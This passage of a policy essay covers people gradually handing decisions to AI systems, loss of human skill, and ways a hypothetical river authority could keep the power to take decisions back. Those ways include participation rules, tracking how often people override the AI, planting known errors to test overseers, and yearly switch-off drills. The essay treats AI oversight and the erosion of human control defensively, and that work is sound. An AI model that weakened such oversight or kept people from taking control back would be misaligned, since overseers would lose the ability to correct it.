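Park and colleagues reply that calculators replaced a very narrow skill. In their model, calculators have a scope of 0.01, meaning 1% of mental work, and AI in 2030 has a scope of 0.80. These are rough guesses, but the distinction makes sense because an engineer who uses a calculator still decides what to calculate and can usually tell when the answer is absurd. In an extension of the model with two skills, people who delegate one can spend the time they save on the other, and their overall ability rises slightly, but only until AI is good at both.

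A stronger objection is that if AI makes better decisions, the drift towards it is an improvement. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, work out when this is true of a worker's output. In their model, someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill. In one example, the tool helps experts and beginners equally. If a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit without AI, a manager who fully expects the loss of skill still adopts the tool when its initial benefit is above 0.75 units. Between 0.75 and 1.25 units, the worker eventually produces less than before, although in this example the loss is never more than about 1.6%. Above 1.25 units, long-run output is higher despite the loss of skill.

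Misaligned incentives make the problem worse. A manager who cares mostly about this year's results may adopt AI even when the worker would be better off without it, which is the trap the paper's title refers to. A water authority director on a three-year contract could easily do the same, at the expense of the hydrologists' skills.

This is a good argument for letting some skills go. If AI forecasts are reliably better and the authority has a backup, it doesn't need to keep its staff as good at forecasting as they were in 2020. The argument doesn't extend to the choice between the reeds and the farm villages, because there is no agreed output to measure. If the residents drifted into leaving that choice to an AI system, rather than deciding to, they would lose their part in making it, which many people value for its own sake, without anyone asking whether the gains were worth the loss.

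Residents' satisfaction would count as some agreement to the drift if they knew about the alternatives and could still choose one, but it would count for much less if an AI system had selected every plan they had seen for ten years.

### Keeping the power to take decisions back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for important decisions. For example, the council with two AI members could require every majority to include at least two people. The two AI members could then no longer win with one human ally, but they could still block any proposal that the people support by only two to one, because two votes are not a majority of five. Letting AI systems advise without voting would be simpler.

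A participation rule also doesn't address agenda control or automation bias. Five people would meet a minimum participation requirement even if they approved every recommendation in ten minutes. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate may fall because the AI has improved or because people have stopped checking. Planting known errors, as some researchers suggest for testing overseers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

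Regular practice without AI has better support. In Park and colleagues' simulation with K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks themselves raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92% increase but still less than a third of full skill. Skill passed 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient, only with 40% practice. The exact figures deserve little confidence, but they suggest that an occasional training day may not be enough.

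Practice can also be part of ordinary work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests interfaces that ask for a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they were using an AI assistant made them rely on it less. A hydrologist could write down a forecast before seeing the AI's, and the council could list its own options before asking the AI for more. For rare events, staff could rehearse with records of past droughts, so trainees could make mistakes without harming anyone's harvest.

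The authority should practise the skills it would need if it took a decision back from the AI. It needs people who can run the river safely under simpler rules, recognise a bad plan and lead a public argument about a better one. It may not need anyone who can match the AI's forecasts.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires expertise, institutional knowledge and working ways to deliberate. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decisions. A river authority could start with an exercise of its own. Once a year, in a quiet season, it could switch off the AI planner for two weeks and see whether:

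- staff can get the data and run the gates without the supplier's help
- the council can draw up and compare three plans by its usual deadline
- the authority can legally and affordably end the contract

The results would be most useful when compared over time. If the council needed two weeks to produce a plan in the first year and eight weeks in the fifth, it would know that its control was weakening while there was still time to act.

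The exercise would not show whether the valley could still switch to a different plan, since farmers may by then have planted orchards that depend on the AI's allocations. Before approving each plan, the council would also have to ask which of the plan's effects could not be undone.
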